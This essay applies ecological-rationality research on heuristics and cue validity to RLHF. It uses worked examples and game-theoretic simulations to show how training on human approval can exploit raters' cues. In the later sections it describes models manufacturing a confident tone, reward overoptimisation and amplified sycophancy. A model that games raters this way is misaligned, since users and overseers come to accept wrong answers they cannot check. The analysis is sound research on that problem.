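# Ecological rationality and AI training against human raters' heuristics

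## Heuristics, the environments they fit, and training on human ratings

Ecological rationality is a research programme in psychology that studies how simple rules of judgement, called heuristics, perform in the environments where people use them. One heuristic is to believe the more confident of two speakers. Another is to prefer the more detailed of two answers to a question one cannot check. Such rules often work, because confidence and detail correlate with knowledge to some degree in much of what people hear and read. The strength of that correlation depends on the speakers and writers, and it can change.

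Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare a model's answers, and training changes the model to produce more of what they preferred. Raters who cannot check an answer have to judge it by features they can see, and training then favours those features whether or not the answer is right. Ecological rationality provides concepts for examining how this affects the raters' judgement.

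### Cues and how to measure them

*Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of a heuristic as a method that ignores part of the available information in order to decide faster, with less effort or more accurately than a complex method would. The possibility of greater accuracy is surprising, since the heuristic uses less information. Heuristics rely on cues, which are observable features from which a judge infers something unobserved. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) opens with the example of male toads in a dark swamp, which judge a rival's size by the pitch of its croak before deciding whether to fight. The paper adds that a tiny toad with a deep croak can deceive its rivals.

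Their main test case was duller and easier to measure. Given two German cities, which has more inhabitants? They took the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people and nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether the city has a football team in the top league. Each cue has a validity, which is how often it points to the right option in the cases where it separates the two:

v = P(a is larger than b, given that a has the feature and b lacks it)

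The football cue has a validity v of 0.87, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. Each cue also has a discrimination rate, the share of all pairs that it separates. If x is the proportion of cities with the feature, y the proportion without it and N the number of cities, the rate is 2xy / (1 − 1/N). The football cue separates 30% of pairs. A good cue needs a fair amount of both validity and discrimination. Being the national capital has a perfect validity of 1.00, but only one city is the capital, so that cue separates only 2% of pairs and is nearly useless.

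A cue's validity depends on what it is used to predict. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, report an experiment by Pohl on Swiss cities in which having heard of a city was a strong cue to its population (validity 0.86) but about as good as chance for its distance from the centre of Switzerland (0.51). People seemed to know this, as their answers followed recognition in 89% of the population questions and 54% of the distance questions.

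### The recognition heuristic

The simplest rule in this literature is that if you recognise only one of two options, you infer that it scores higher on whatever you are judging. This works where recognition is a valid cue, usually because people talk more about big or successful things.

*Environments That Make Us Smart*, a short 2007 review by Todd and Gigerenzer, illustrates this with tennis. Researchers asked people which players in the 2003 Wimbledon men's tournament they had heard of, then predicted that the player more people recognised would win each match. These predictions were right for 72% of matches, compared with 69% for predictions based on the Wimbledon experts' ratings.

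Todd and Gigerenzer credit the 72% to tennis novices, which slightly overstates how well ignorance performed. Herzog and Hertwig (2011), in *The wisdom of ignorant crowds*, list the source of that figure as 29 amateur tennis players. A separate group of 96 university students, who typically recognised only 5% of the names, reached 64%. Two official rankings of professional players scored 68% and 66%, and betting odds scored 79%. Partial ignorance still matched the official rankings, though not the betting odds. The same was true two years later, when Scheibehenne and Bröder (2007), in *Predicting Wimbledon 2005 tennis results by mere player name recognition*, got 70% from amateurs and laypeople together, compared with 79% from the bookmakers.

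The same data show why validity and discrimination rate need separate names. By Herzog and Hertwig's figures for 2003, the typical amateur recognized just one of the two players in 41% of matches, and that player won 70% of those. With guesses on the rest, the amateur was right 58% of the time overall. The students' recognition was nearly as valid, at 67%, but the typical student recognized just one of the two players in only 13% of matches, and so did barely better than chance. Pooling many people's recognition gave a prediction for almost every match and cancelled out some individual quirks.

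Recognition fails as a guide to success when fame and success are not correlated. Scheibehenne and Bröder mention Björn Borg, who stayed famous long after he stopped winning. They also note that the same rule, relying on recognition of company names, predicted share performance well in one study, during a rising market, but failed completely in another under different market conditions.

### Take The Best

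When a person recognises both options, recognition cannot decide between them. Take The Best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein set out in the 1996 paper, extends the rule to that case. It assumes the person has a rough sense of which cues are more valid.

1. If you recognise only one option, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess. If you recognise both, go on.
2. Recall what you know about both options on the most valid cue.
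3. Check whether the cue separates them, meaning that one option has the feature and the other does not, or you do not know that it does.
4. If it does, stop looking. If it does not, go back to step 2 with the next most valid cue.
5. Choose the option that has the feature. If you run out of cues, guess.

Take The Best does not weigh cues against each other. In one of their illustrations, city *a* has the top cue and city *b* lacks it, but *b* has three favourable cues in total and *a* has two. A person who counts cues chooses *b*, while a person using Take The Best chooses *a* on the top cue alone and never looks at the others.

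When Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated this rule against five methods that combine all the cues, including multiple regression, it matched or beat each of them in accuracy. This is partly because of how the cues can be weighted. If their importance falls as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, the later cues can never add up to more than the first, so they cannot change the decision. The rule also has little to estimate. A method that estimates many weights from a small sample will fit chance patterns in that sample and apply them to new cases, an error the simpler rule largely avoids. How often real environments favor the rule is an empirical question. *Ecological rationality and economics* (Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023) cites an analysis by Şimşek of 51 real data sets. In the median set, a rule that stops at the first cue that separates the options did as well as a linear model in about 90% of decisions.

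Todd and Gigerenzer set out the conditions for four heuristics:

| Heuristic | What the person does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Chooses the only option they recognise | Recognition points to the right option more than half the time |
| Take The Best | Decides on the most valid cue that separates the options | Cue validities differ widely, and cues overlap moderately or heavily in what they indicate |
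| Tallying | Counts the cues in favour of each option, all with equal weight | Cue validities are similar, and cues overlap little |
| Try-a-dozen | Looks at twelve options, then takes the next one better than all of them | Options come one at a time from an unknown range, with no going back |

Everything in the right-hand column describes the judge's environment. Other people create parts of that environment, sometimes badly. Todd and Gigerenzer give the example of the claim in some leaflets that breast screening cuts deaths by 25%, when the underlying change is from four deaths in a thousand women to three. Readers who take a large percentage as a sign of a large benefit are using a reasonable rule, but the leaflets mislead them.

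Psychologists have argued for decades over how to describe such a mistake. The heuristics-and-biases tradition, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded in the 1970s, measures judgements against the norms of logic, probability and rational choice, and treats systematic departures from them as biases, comparable to optical illusions. Researchers in ecological rationality instead ask how often the rule behind a judgement succeeds in the cases a person ordinarily meets. Suppose a reader accepts a false answer because it sounds confident. The older tradition would document this as a bias. Ecological researchers would agree that it is an error, but would conclude little about the reader until they knew how often confident answers are false where that reader usually finds them, and whether the experimenter hand-picked the exceptions. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, who are firmly on the ecological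 side, complain that the older tradition relied on vague labels for mental processes and on problems that are rare outside the laboratory. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Todd and Gigerenzer accept that people can be led to use a heuristic in the wrong environment and will then go wrong. The ecological account has one practical advantage for the study of AI training, because it identifies a quantity to track, the validity of the rater's cues.

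### How training on human ratings works

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict text. It learns to continue almost any passage plausibly, but this does not yet make it good at answering questions. RLHF is part of a later phase called post-training, and its standard form has three stages.

The developer first collects comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two of the model's answers, and picks the better one. Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to rank two answers than to score each one consistently from day to day.

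Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the usual formulation, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If answer A leads by one point, the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose it, and if A leads by two points, 88%. Fitting adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Whether an answer is true affects the fit only through the raters' choices. If raters tended to prefer confident answers, the model will give confident answers high scores.

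In the last stage the developer trains the language model itself, which at this point goes by the name of the policy: a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The policy writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. No person needs to read these answers, so a limited stock of human comparisons can steer a great deal of training. The quantity that the algorithm pushes up is, on average,

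r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drift. It grows when the policy gives an answer much more probability than the starting model did, and β sets its price. Developers include it because the reward model learned from answers fairly close to the starting model's, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. A high β keeps the policy near home, while a low one permits stronger optimisation pressure. Many developers then repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, so that raters in later rounds judge answers from a model that earlier ratings have already shaped.

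### Correctness, approval and proxy reward

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Correctness is how often the answers are right. Approval is how often raters accept them. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, usually the reward model's output.

Approval can rise while correctness stays the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Raters accept 54 of the right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so approval is 64% and the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters accept) is 25%. After training, the model still gets 60 right, but raters now accept 56 of the right answers and 28 of the wrong ones. Approval is now 84% and the false positive rate is 70%. A developer who looked only at approval would wrongly conclude that the model had become much better.

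The proxy reward can also diverge from the raters' approval. Suppose raters preferred longer answers because the longer ones in their sample happened to be more thorough, and the reward model learned to score length itself. The policy can then gain reward by padding its answers, even where the raters would find the padding tiresome. More comparisons or a better reward model can narrow this gap, but not the gap between approval and correctness, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' mistakes.

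For some requests, a rater's approval is close to the actual goal. A warmer birthday message, for example, succeeds mostly if people like it. The problem arises only when an answer can be wrong and a rater can fail to notice, but this is true of many questions people ask.

### Who gives the ratings, and what else shapes a model

Human feedback comes from paid annotators and from users. Paid annotators follow written guidelines, usually compare answers side by side, and judge questions that somebody else asked. They may have time to look things up, or may be working quickly through a long queue on a subject they barely know. Users rate answers to their own questions, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or by choosing between two versions. They know what they meant and what they needed, but they often asked because they did not know the answer, they have not been taught how to judge it,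 and only some of them leave a rating. They also have their own opinions at stake and like answers that agree with them. Users who run a piece of code or follow a recipe find out whether it worked, but a rating given straight after reading comes too early to reflect that.

Annotators and users therefore rely on different cues. A developer can tell annotators to stop rewarding length, or pay them to check sources. With users, the developer mainly chooses which ratings to collect and how much weight to give them.

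Human ratings are also not the only training signal. In AI feedback, a language model compares the responses, often against a written list of principles. In automatic checking, a program runs tests on a piece of code or compares the final number in a mathematics problem with the known answer. These checks tie the reward to correctness far more closely than a rater's impression can, although a model may still pass a test without solving the problem. They are available only where someone can write the check, which excludes most advice, explanation and summary. AI feedback can cover those areas, but the judging model learned from human writing and often from human ratings too, so it may well have learned to rely on the same cues as human raters.

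People still help train models at the leading companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes post-training aimed at the values in a published document, Claude's constitution. It also describes crowd workers, who are paid to help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", where preference selection means choosing the better answer. The card gives no proportions, so it doesn't show how much human preference shaped the finished model.

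### The rater's cues and where they came from

In their 2011 review, Gigerenzer and Goldstein attach a precondition to the recognition heuristic that applies to cues of any kind. Even if a cue is valid across a whole class of cases, the particular case must be a fair sample from that class. When the two psychologists asked audiences outside the United States whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more people, some listeners who had never heard of Milwaukee chose it because they suspected a trick. The correct answer was Detroit, but their suspicion was reasonable, since a questioner who picks pairs for their surprise value can make a good cue useless. Without a warning sign, people seem not to be suspicious enough. In another of Pohl's experiments, on the heights of mountains, recognition was close to chance as a guide for the selected pairs, but participants still followed it at a high rate.

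RLHF also selects for answers that raters approve, so it can exploit their cues without anyone intending to trick them. Raters learned those cues from teachers, colleagues, reference books and strangers on the internet. Some of those people wanted to please or persuade, but no one had trained them, answer by answer, on this rater's approval. For the most part, they made up what the psychologist Keith Stanovich calls a benign environment, one with useful cues that nobody is adjusting to exploit the people who rely on them. The answers in RLHF come from a policy that training has moved towards whatever raters approved before. Even if confidence, detail and fluency were valid cues in the earlier environment, it is unclear how valid they still are for the policy's answers.

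## The dispute over whether heuristics survive an opponent that adapts

Keith Stanovich contrasts benign environments with hostile ones in *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World*, his 2021 Quillette review of a book on rationality by the psychologist Steven Pinker. An environment is hostile if it offers few usable cues, or misleading ones. A benign environment can turn hostile when other agents, such as advertisers in Stanovich's example, work out which simple cues people use and arrange them for their own advantage.

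On this definition, hostility depends partly on how others respond to the judge. A person could rely on a cue for years with good results, then start to go wrong only because somebody noticed and exploited it. For hostile environments, Stanovich advises overriding quick judgements with slow, deliberate reasoning, but he points out that even willing, intelligent people can fail at this if they lack the specialised knowledge to work out the right answer. Raters who cannot check an answer lack that knowledge, so they can fail in the same way.

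### Catching a ball and catching a liar

The philosopher Kim Sterelny had already turned this worry into an objection to research on simple heuristics. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Sterelny treats thought as a response to threat. Competitors and enemies do physical harm, but they also make the world harder to know, because they lie, hide and pass for something they are not. Sterelny wrote, "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," and expected simple rules of thumb to fail against opponents who deceive in these ways.

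A favourite example in the heuristics literature is catching a ball. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe how a player can catch a ball that is already high in the air by fixing their gaze on it, running, and adjusting their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player reaches the landing point without calculating the ball's speed, its spin or the wind. The ball does not adapt to the player. Gigerenzer and Brighton add that animals use the same rule to catch prey, so it evidently works against some resistance. But a liar who adopts an honest tone interferes with the cue itself, which a hare does not do when it dodges, because its pursuer can still see where it is.

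Sterelny also complained that the tests in which heuristics did well seldom involved anything competitive or responsive. This was a fair description of the best-known tests. In one, the task was to infer which of two German cities had more people from cues such as whether each had a football team, and cities do not acquire teams to influence that inference.

Researchers in ecological rationality accept that other people shape the environments in which we make decisions, sometimes with a particular heuristic in mind. Todd and Gigerenzer report that 28% of Americans become potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% of French people. They attribute the gap to people in both countries using the same heuristic, which is to stick with the default. Most American states require people to opt in, while people in France are potential donors unless they opt out. Whoever sets the default can therefore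 influence the choices of a whole population without deceiving anyone.

They also deny that people follow cues blindly. Few people who have heard of Chernobyl assume it is a large city for that reason, because they know why they have heard of it. This is a good defence where the judge knows how the cue arose, but a rater usually cannot tell whether a model sounds confident because its answer is well supported or because earlier raters liked confidence. Todd and Gigerenzer leave open how people work out which kind of environment they are in, and the participants in Pohl's mountain experiment kept following recognition when it was close to useless.

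### A tournament of simple and complex strategies

Researchers already knew that simple rules could do well when the same players meet repeatedly. A famous example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Researchers knew much less about single encounters with an unknown opponent. In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds* (2020), Spiliopoulos and Hertwig quote Sterelny's remark about liars and use simulations to test the general claim behind it.

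In Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's games, two players each choose once, at the same time. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig drew the payoffs at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. They varied the number of actions available to each player (from 2 to 20), the share of payoffs hidden (from none to 80%), and the correlation between the two players' payoffs. A correlation of −0.5 makes a game competitive, since what is good for one player tends to be bad for the other. At 0.5 the players' interests mostly agree, and 0 is neutral. For each combination they generated 25,000 games and played ten strategies against one another and against themselves. One strategy chose at random, and another looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The other eight were heuristics that experimenters have seen people use.

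A small game with invented payoffs shows how the most successful heuristic works. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 60, 50 | 20, 80 | 85, 30 |
| **Middle** | 30, 40 | 35, 25 | 40, 20 |
| **Down** | 50, 65 | 45, 15 | 25, 55 |

A Level-1 player ignores the opponent's payoffs, averages their own payoffs for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. The row player's averages are 55, 35 and 40, so they choose Up. This is the best reply to an opponent who picks at random. A Level-2 player assumes the opponent is using Level-1 and chooses the best reply to that. A column player who reasons this way expects Up and chooses Centre. The column player then earns 80, and the row player gets 20, their lowest payoff in that row.

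Spiliopoulos and Hertwig scored each strategy in three ways. The average criterion gives its mean payoff when every type of opponent is equally likely. The worst-case criterion gives its mean payoff against whichever strategy hurts it most. The robustness criterion considers every possible mixture of opponents and reports the strategy's average percentile rank, where 100 would mean that it always came first. The results for competitive games, averaged over all sizes and all levels of missing information, include these:

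| Strategy | What the player does | Average | Worst case | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | Takes the action with the best average payoff | 16.0 | −23.5 | 79 |
| Dominance-1 | Does the same after ruling out actions that could never suit the opponent | 16.4 | −21.6 | 86 |
| MaxMin | Takes the action whose lowest payoff is highest | 12.5 | 3.8 | 68 |
| Level-2 | Replies to a Level-1 opponent | 12.4 | −39.1 | 66 |
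| Level-3 | Replies to a Level-2 opponent | 12.1 | −2.1 | 65 |
| Nash equilibrium | Plays its part in an equilibrium, if there is one | 1.9 | −8.7 | 33 |
| Random | Picks any action | −4.3 | −15.3 | 5 |

Level-1 and its close relative Dominance-1 lead on two of the three criteria even in games where interests conflict, and on all three in neutral games. Level-1 is also the strategy people use most often in six of the eleven experimental analyses that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig list. They conclude that their findings challenge Sterelny's expectation that simple rules falter in competition.

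The comparison with the Nash strategy somewhat favours the heuristics. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig counted only equilibria in which each player chooses a single action, and 93% of competitive games with twenty actions have none. In those games, their Nash player picked an action at random. The textbook solution is to randomise with specifically chosen probabilities, but they excluded this as too demanding for a person, since listing all the equilibria of one such game took a computer more than eight hours. Among games that did have a single-action equilibrium, the Nash strategy joined Level-1 and Dominance-1 at the top on the average criterion, but still lagged on the worst-case criterion.

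### The opponent that best exploits Level-1

Sterelny's liar adapts to the person being deceived, so the reply to him depends on whether any opponent in the tournament had adapted to the heuristic it met. One opponent, Level-2, had, because it is by definition the best reply to Level-1. In competitive games, Level-1 gained between 10 and 32 points against each of the other nine strategies but lost 23.5 against Level-2, as the table shows. That was worse than the result of a player choosing at random, who lost only about 5 points against Level-2.

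The loss grows with the number of options the exploiter has. If both players can see every payoff, the way Spiliopoulos and Hertwig drew the payoffs implies that a Level-1 player meeting a Level-2 opponent earns, on average,

100 × M(n) × (1/√n + ρ)

where n is the number of actions, ρ is the correlation between the players' payoffs, and M(n) is the largest value one expects among n draws from a standard normal distribution. The 1/√n term is Level-1's gain from choosing the action with the best average. The ρ term is the effect of the opponent then picking its own favourite outcome from those that remain. With ρ at −0.5, Level-1 gains 12 points when there are two actions, breaks even with four, and loses 52 with twenty. The simulations show the same pattern. Level-1's worst case was tolerable in competitive games with up to five actions and poor in larger ones. A language model composing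 free text has vastly more than twenty options.

A Level-2 opponent helps a Level-1 player when ρ is positive. In games where the players' interests mostly agreed, Level-1 earned 74.1 against Level-2, its best result against any opponent. In neutral games it earned 23.4 against Level-2, about what it earned against most other opponents. A Level-2 player predicts what Level-1 will do and chooses the move that is best for itself, and whether this hurts Level-1 depends on how far their interests conflict.

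Level-1's strong overall scores also depend on exploiters being uncommon. Suppose a share q of opponents use Level-2 and the rest are split evenly among the other nine strategies. Based on the pairwise results for competitive games, Level-1 earns about 19.8 − 43.3q, while the cautious MaxMin earns 12.8 − 9.0q. MaxMin does better once Level-2 players exceed about a fifth of the population, and Level-1 loses on average once they exceed 46%. The robustness criterion gives this danger little weight because it treats every mixture of strategies as equally likely, and Level-2 players form a majority in well under 1% of mixtures.

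Greater complexity does not necessarily protect a strategy from exploitation. Level-2 requires more information and reasoning than Level-1, but it fared worse against its own exploiter than Level-1 did, losing 39.1 to Level-3. MaxMin's worst-case figure of 3.8 does not show that it is safe, because no strategy in the tournament was designed as a best reply to it. The worst-case column therefore compares strategies that met a tailored opponent with strategies that did not.

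Spiliopoulos and Hertwig have a good answer to the broad claim that simple rules fail in competition. But their own results support Sterelny when the opponent has adapted to the rule and has interests that conflict with those of the player using it. They also leave the deception part of his objection untested, because no player in these games can lie. Some payoffs are missing at random, but nobody chooses which ones to hide or replaces them with false numbers. A deceived Level-1 player could presumably do worse than −23.5.

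None of the ten strategies learns. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig expect that if successful strategies spread, Level-1 and Dominance-1 would remain important in many environments. But in games that reward outsmarting an opponent, they think Level-2 would tend to emerge where Level-1 is common, then Level-3, and so on. This is a conjecture, although they cite Spiliopoulos's earlier work on small games, in which populations of neural networks came to behave much like these levels without being programmed to.

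### Whether an optimiser without intent is an adversary

In RLHF, the reward model predicts which answer raters will prefer, and training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This loosely resembles a Level-2 player, who predicts the opponent's choice and makes the best reply to it. The match is inexact because the reward model predicts imperfectly, the penalty for drift stops the policy short of a full best reply, and a rater judges a text while a player chooses an action. The main reason to prefer Level-1 in the tournament is that a player who knows nothing about the opponent is usually wise not to bet on any particular one. That reason doesn't apply to a rater, who knows, or could know, that ratings shaped the model, so the relevant score is the one against an opponent that adapts.

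The timing also favours the policy. In the last stage of training, it adjusts repeatedly to a fixed record of raters' past choices. The raters cannot respond, because nobody needs to show them the policy's answers during this stage. They may notice a change when the next round of comparisons begins, but by then the policy has already adapted to their earlier choices. New raters reduce this advantage somewhat, but only if they rely on different cues, and they may well not if they follow the same guidelines and have the same gaps in their knowledge.

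Read literally, Stanovich's definition of a hostile environment does not cover AI training against raters' heuristics. He writes of individuals who exploit and agents who discern cues and arrange them for their own advantage. A training algorithm does not seek an advantage or intend to deceive. One could reasonably argue that an environment without an exploiter is still benign, even if people judge badly in it.

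However, the literal reading does not fit the definition's purpose. Exploiters matter to a heuristic because their adjustments weaken the link between a cue and what it used to indicate, and this can happen without a motive. Hoverflies, for example, look like wasps because birds left the more wasp-like ones alone. Level-2 also needs no intent to harm Level-1, since a program can carry it out in a few lines. It seems better to treat RLHF as a hostile environment wherever training adjusts answers to raters' cues and this raises approval without a matching rise in correctness.

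Hostility is a matter of degree. A true adversary wants the rater to be wrong, whereas training on ratings reinforces whatever raters accept. On questions raters can check easily, this pushes the policy towards correct answers, much as Level-2 helps Level-1 when their interests agree. The conflict arises on questions where a wrong answer can earn at least as much approval as a right one. Intent would make some difference even there, because a liar who knows the truth can choose which evidence to withhold and change approach when the listener looks doubtful, while an algorithm without intent can only reinforce what has tended to earn approval.

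Some researchers in the ecological tradition worried about machine-made information before chatbots were common. In *The Winds of Change*, Marewski and Hoffrage (2021) list ways in which digital environments differ from those people evolved in. One is that computer programs can alter or create information without the recipient knowing, which they think is new in human evolutionary history. The chapter is openly speculative, and they say they are playing devil's advocate. To illustrate how a heuristic can outlive its environment, they imagine a Lakota man born in 1860 who learns by imitation that stealing horses from other tribes earns respect. After the army confines his people to a reservation, the same imitation leads to prison. Unlike the recipients Marewski and Hoffrage describe, raters know that a machine wrote the text, but they seldom know which of the text's features training has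 strengthened.

### From a false assumption to a refuted theory

Three separate claims need different evidence: that RLHF breaks the assumption of an environment that does not adapt, that this makes raters' heuristics perform worse, and that ecological rationality is therefore wrong.

The assumption is false because training changes the policy in response to ratings, as developers intend. The only dispute is whether an adjustment the policy makes without intent should count as adaptation, and the case for counting it is strong.

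Adaptation can leave a cue as reliable as it was or even make it more reliable. If raters could spot misplaced confidence often enough, for instance, training might produce a model that sounded confident mainly when it was right, and confidence would become a better cue than it is in human writing. For heuristics to perform worse, training must produce the cue more easily than the quality it stands for, and raters must keep using the cue afterwards. Both conditions are plausible for confidence and detail on subjects a rater barely knows, but experiments are needed to test whether they hold, and by how much.

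Even if raters' accuracy does fall, this would not refute ecological rationality, because the theory has never held that heuristics work everywhere. Todd and Gigerenzer say the research aims to find which environments allow a heuristic to succeed "and where it will fail". Hertwig and Herzog (2009), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, extend the approach to social life and reject the idea that these heuristics succeed unconditionally. They borrow Dan Sperber's distinction between a heuristic's proper domain, roughly the situations it developed to handle, and its actual domain, everything people now apply it to. The heuristic can be expected to work if the actual domain still has the informational structure of the proper one. For a rater's heuristics, the proper domain is mostly human speech and writing, but the actual domain now includes AI answers shaped by ratings.

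A critic might reply that a theory compatible with both success and failure is compatible with anything. This would be fair if researchers diagnosed a bad environment only after seeing bad judgements. But they can measure cue validity separately and work out the expected accuracy in advance. Someone who follows a single cue, and guesses when it does not separate the options, will be right with probability

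dv + (1 − d)/2

where d is the discrimination rate and v the validity. For the typical amateur at Wimbledon in 2003, with d at 0.41 and v at 0.70, this gives the 58% that Herzog and Hertwig reported. Now imagine that a confident tone separates half of all pairs of answers. With a validity of 0.8, a rater who relies on it will be right 65% of the time. If training lowers the validity to 0.4, the same rater will be right 45% of the time and would do better to toss a coin. The theory implies this failure before anyone has tested a rater.

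Todd and Gigerenzer make another prediction that is easier to refute. They expect people to be ecologically rational, meaning that they tend to pick heuristics that suit their environment, because evolution and learning have shaped the mind. They cite experiments in which people switched between Take The Best and a weighted sum of the cues, depending on which was more accurate. If raters kept trusting a cue long after training had made it unreliable, that would count against this prediction, at least for people in the raters' position.

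Marewski and Hoffrage contrast tasks in which people soon find out whether they were right, such as deciding whether a mushroom is poisonous and then eating it, with tasks in which they may never find out. People have much less chance to learn from their mistakes in the second kind of task. An annotator who approves a wrong answer about tax law, for example, will usually not find out that it was wrong.

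## What theory predicts when a rater's cues become the training target

Training on approval can make a model's answers more accurate and its wrong answers harder for raters to spot. An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen at once and when the accuracy gain disappears.

### One cue and one rater

Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right. A confident tone appears in 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The rater cannot check the answers, so they accept every confident answer and reject the rest. Out of 100 answers, the numbers are:

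| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 48 | 12 |
| **Wrong** | 16 | 24 |

The rater accepts 64 answers, and 75% of those are right. The false positive rate is 40%, because 16 of the 40 wrong answers sound confident. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, only the right answer sounds confident in 48% of pairs, and only the wrong one does in 8%. The cue's validity is therefore 48/56, or 86%, which is about the same as the validity of the football cue for German cities.

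Now a developer trains the model on this rater's approval, with a reward r of 1 for a confident answer and 0 for any other. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a known result about the policy that best trades reward against drift from the starting model:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Here β measures optimisation pressure, so a higher β means a policy further from the starting model. This β is the reciprocal of the one in the earlier training objective, which set the penalty for drifting from that model.

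When β is 2, each confident answer has a weight of exp(2), or about 7.4. The table's 48 right and 16 wrong confident answers become 355 and 118, while the 12 and 24 that don't sound confident don't change. Of the new total of 509, 367 (72%) are right. Of the 142 wrong answers, 118 sound confident, so the false positive rate rises from 40% to 83%.

| | Right | Accepted | False positive rate | Wrong and accepted, as a share of all answers |
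|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 64% | 40% | 16% |
| β = 1 | 68% | 83% | 64% | 21% |
| β = 2 | 72% | 93% | 83% | 23% |
| β = 4 | 75% | 99% | 97% | 25% |
| Unlimited β | 75% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Confident tone added to every answer | 60% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Training increases the share of correct answers, but only up to 75%, the share of confident answers that were correct before training. At that point the rater accepts every answer. Someone who relies on the rater's rule also believes more falsehoods than before, even though the model produces fewer of them. At β = 2, wrong answers have fallen from 40 in 100 to 28, but the number that the rater accepts has risen from 16 to 23.

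The cue's validity stays at 86% at any finite β. Reweighting multiplies the odds of a confident tone by the same factor in right and wrong answers, so the ratio of the two odds doesn't change. But the discrimination rate falls. A confident tone separated 56% of the pairs of right and wrong answers before training, but separates only 19% at β = 2. A rater who compares such a pair, and guesses when both answers sound alike, would be right 70% of the time before training and 57% at β = 2. A researcher who tracked only validity would miss this loss.

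### Selecting a cue and manufacturing it

The last row of the table describes a policy that can add a confident tone to any answer. Approval is again 100%, but correctness is back at 60%, because the policy has changed only how its answers sound. Selection favours answers that already had the cue, and some of those had it because they were right. Manufacturing the cue removes that connection, so correctness is 15 points lower than under selection at the same level of approval.

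The reweighting formula doesn't guarantee the better outcome, even though it never rewrites an answer, because it reweights answers separately for each prompt. If the model has no right answers to a question, training can only favor wrong answers that sound better. The calculation above assumed that the model gives a mixture of right and wrong answers to the same question. Suppose instead that it answers 60% of questions correctly every time and the other 40% wrongly every time, with a confident tone as common as before in each group. At β = 2, approval rises to 91% and the false positive rate to 83%, but correctness stays at 60%.

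Real training also adjusts weights that all the model's answers share, so it may be easier for a model to learn to sound confident in every answer than to learn which answers are right. This is a plausible reason to expect models to manufacture the cue, but only experiments can show how much they do this.

Adding a cue artificially does not by itself make it misleading. If the policy adds a confident tone to half of the answers that lacked it, regardless of whether they are right, the cue's validity falls from 86% to 79%, and it approaches 75% as the tone becomes universal. Validity drops below 50%, so that a rater would do better to prefer the hesitant answer, only if wrong answers sound confident more often than right ones.

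### Goodhart's law

These effects are instances of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart for his work on monetary policy in the 1970s. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the usual wording in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They apply David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this happens.

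- **Regressional:** the measure combines the thing one wants with something else, so selecting for a high score also selects for the something else.
- **Causal:** the measure goes along with quality without producing it. If informative answers tend to be long, making an answer longer does not make it more informative.
- **Extremal:** the measure works in the usual range and fails outside it. Longer answers may be better up to a page and worse at five.
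- **Adversarial:** the policy actively manipulates the measure.

Selection in the worked example is regressional, and manufacture is causal. The practical difference is that the regressional effect alone need not make anything worse. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed, then each extra point of score brings on average

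Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. If the noise varies as much as quality does, half of every gain is real. The improvement is smaller than it looks, but it never reverses.

### Which behaviours training amplifies

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result about the reweighted policy. Take any feature of an answer that someone can express as a number g, such as 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. Then

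average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers to the prompt, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the same answers. Training makes a behaviour more common if it already tends to occur in the answers that earn high reward. In the worked example, the covariance between being right and exp(βr) is 0.61 and Z is 5.09, which gives the rise of 12 points. Being wrong and confident also has a positive covariance with exp(βr), so it becomes more common too.

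Their main interest is sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's false belief. Suppose a user states such a belief, and each answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Sycophancy increases if the average of exp(βr) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections.

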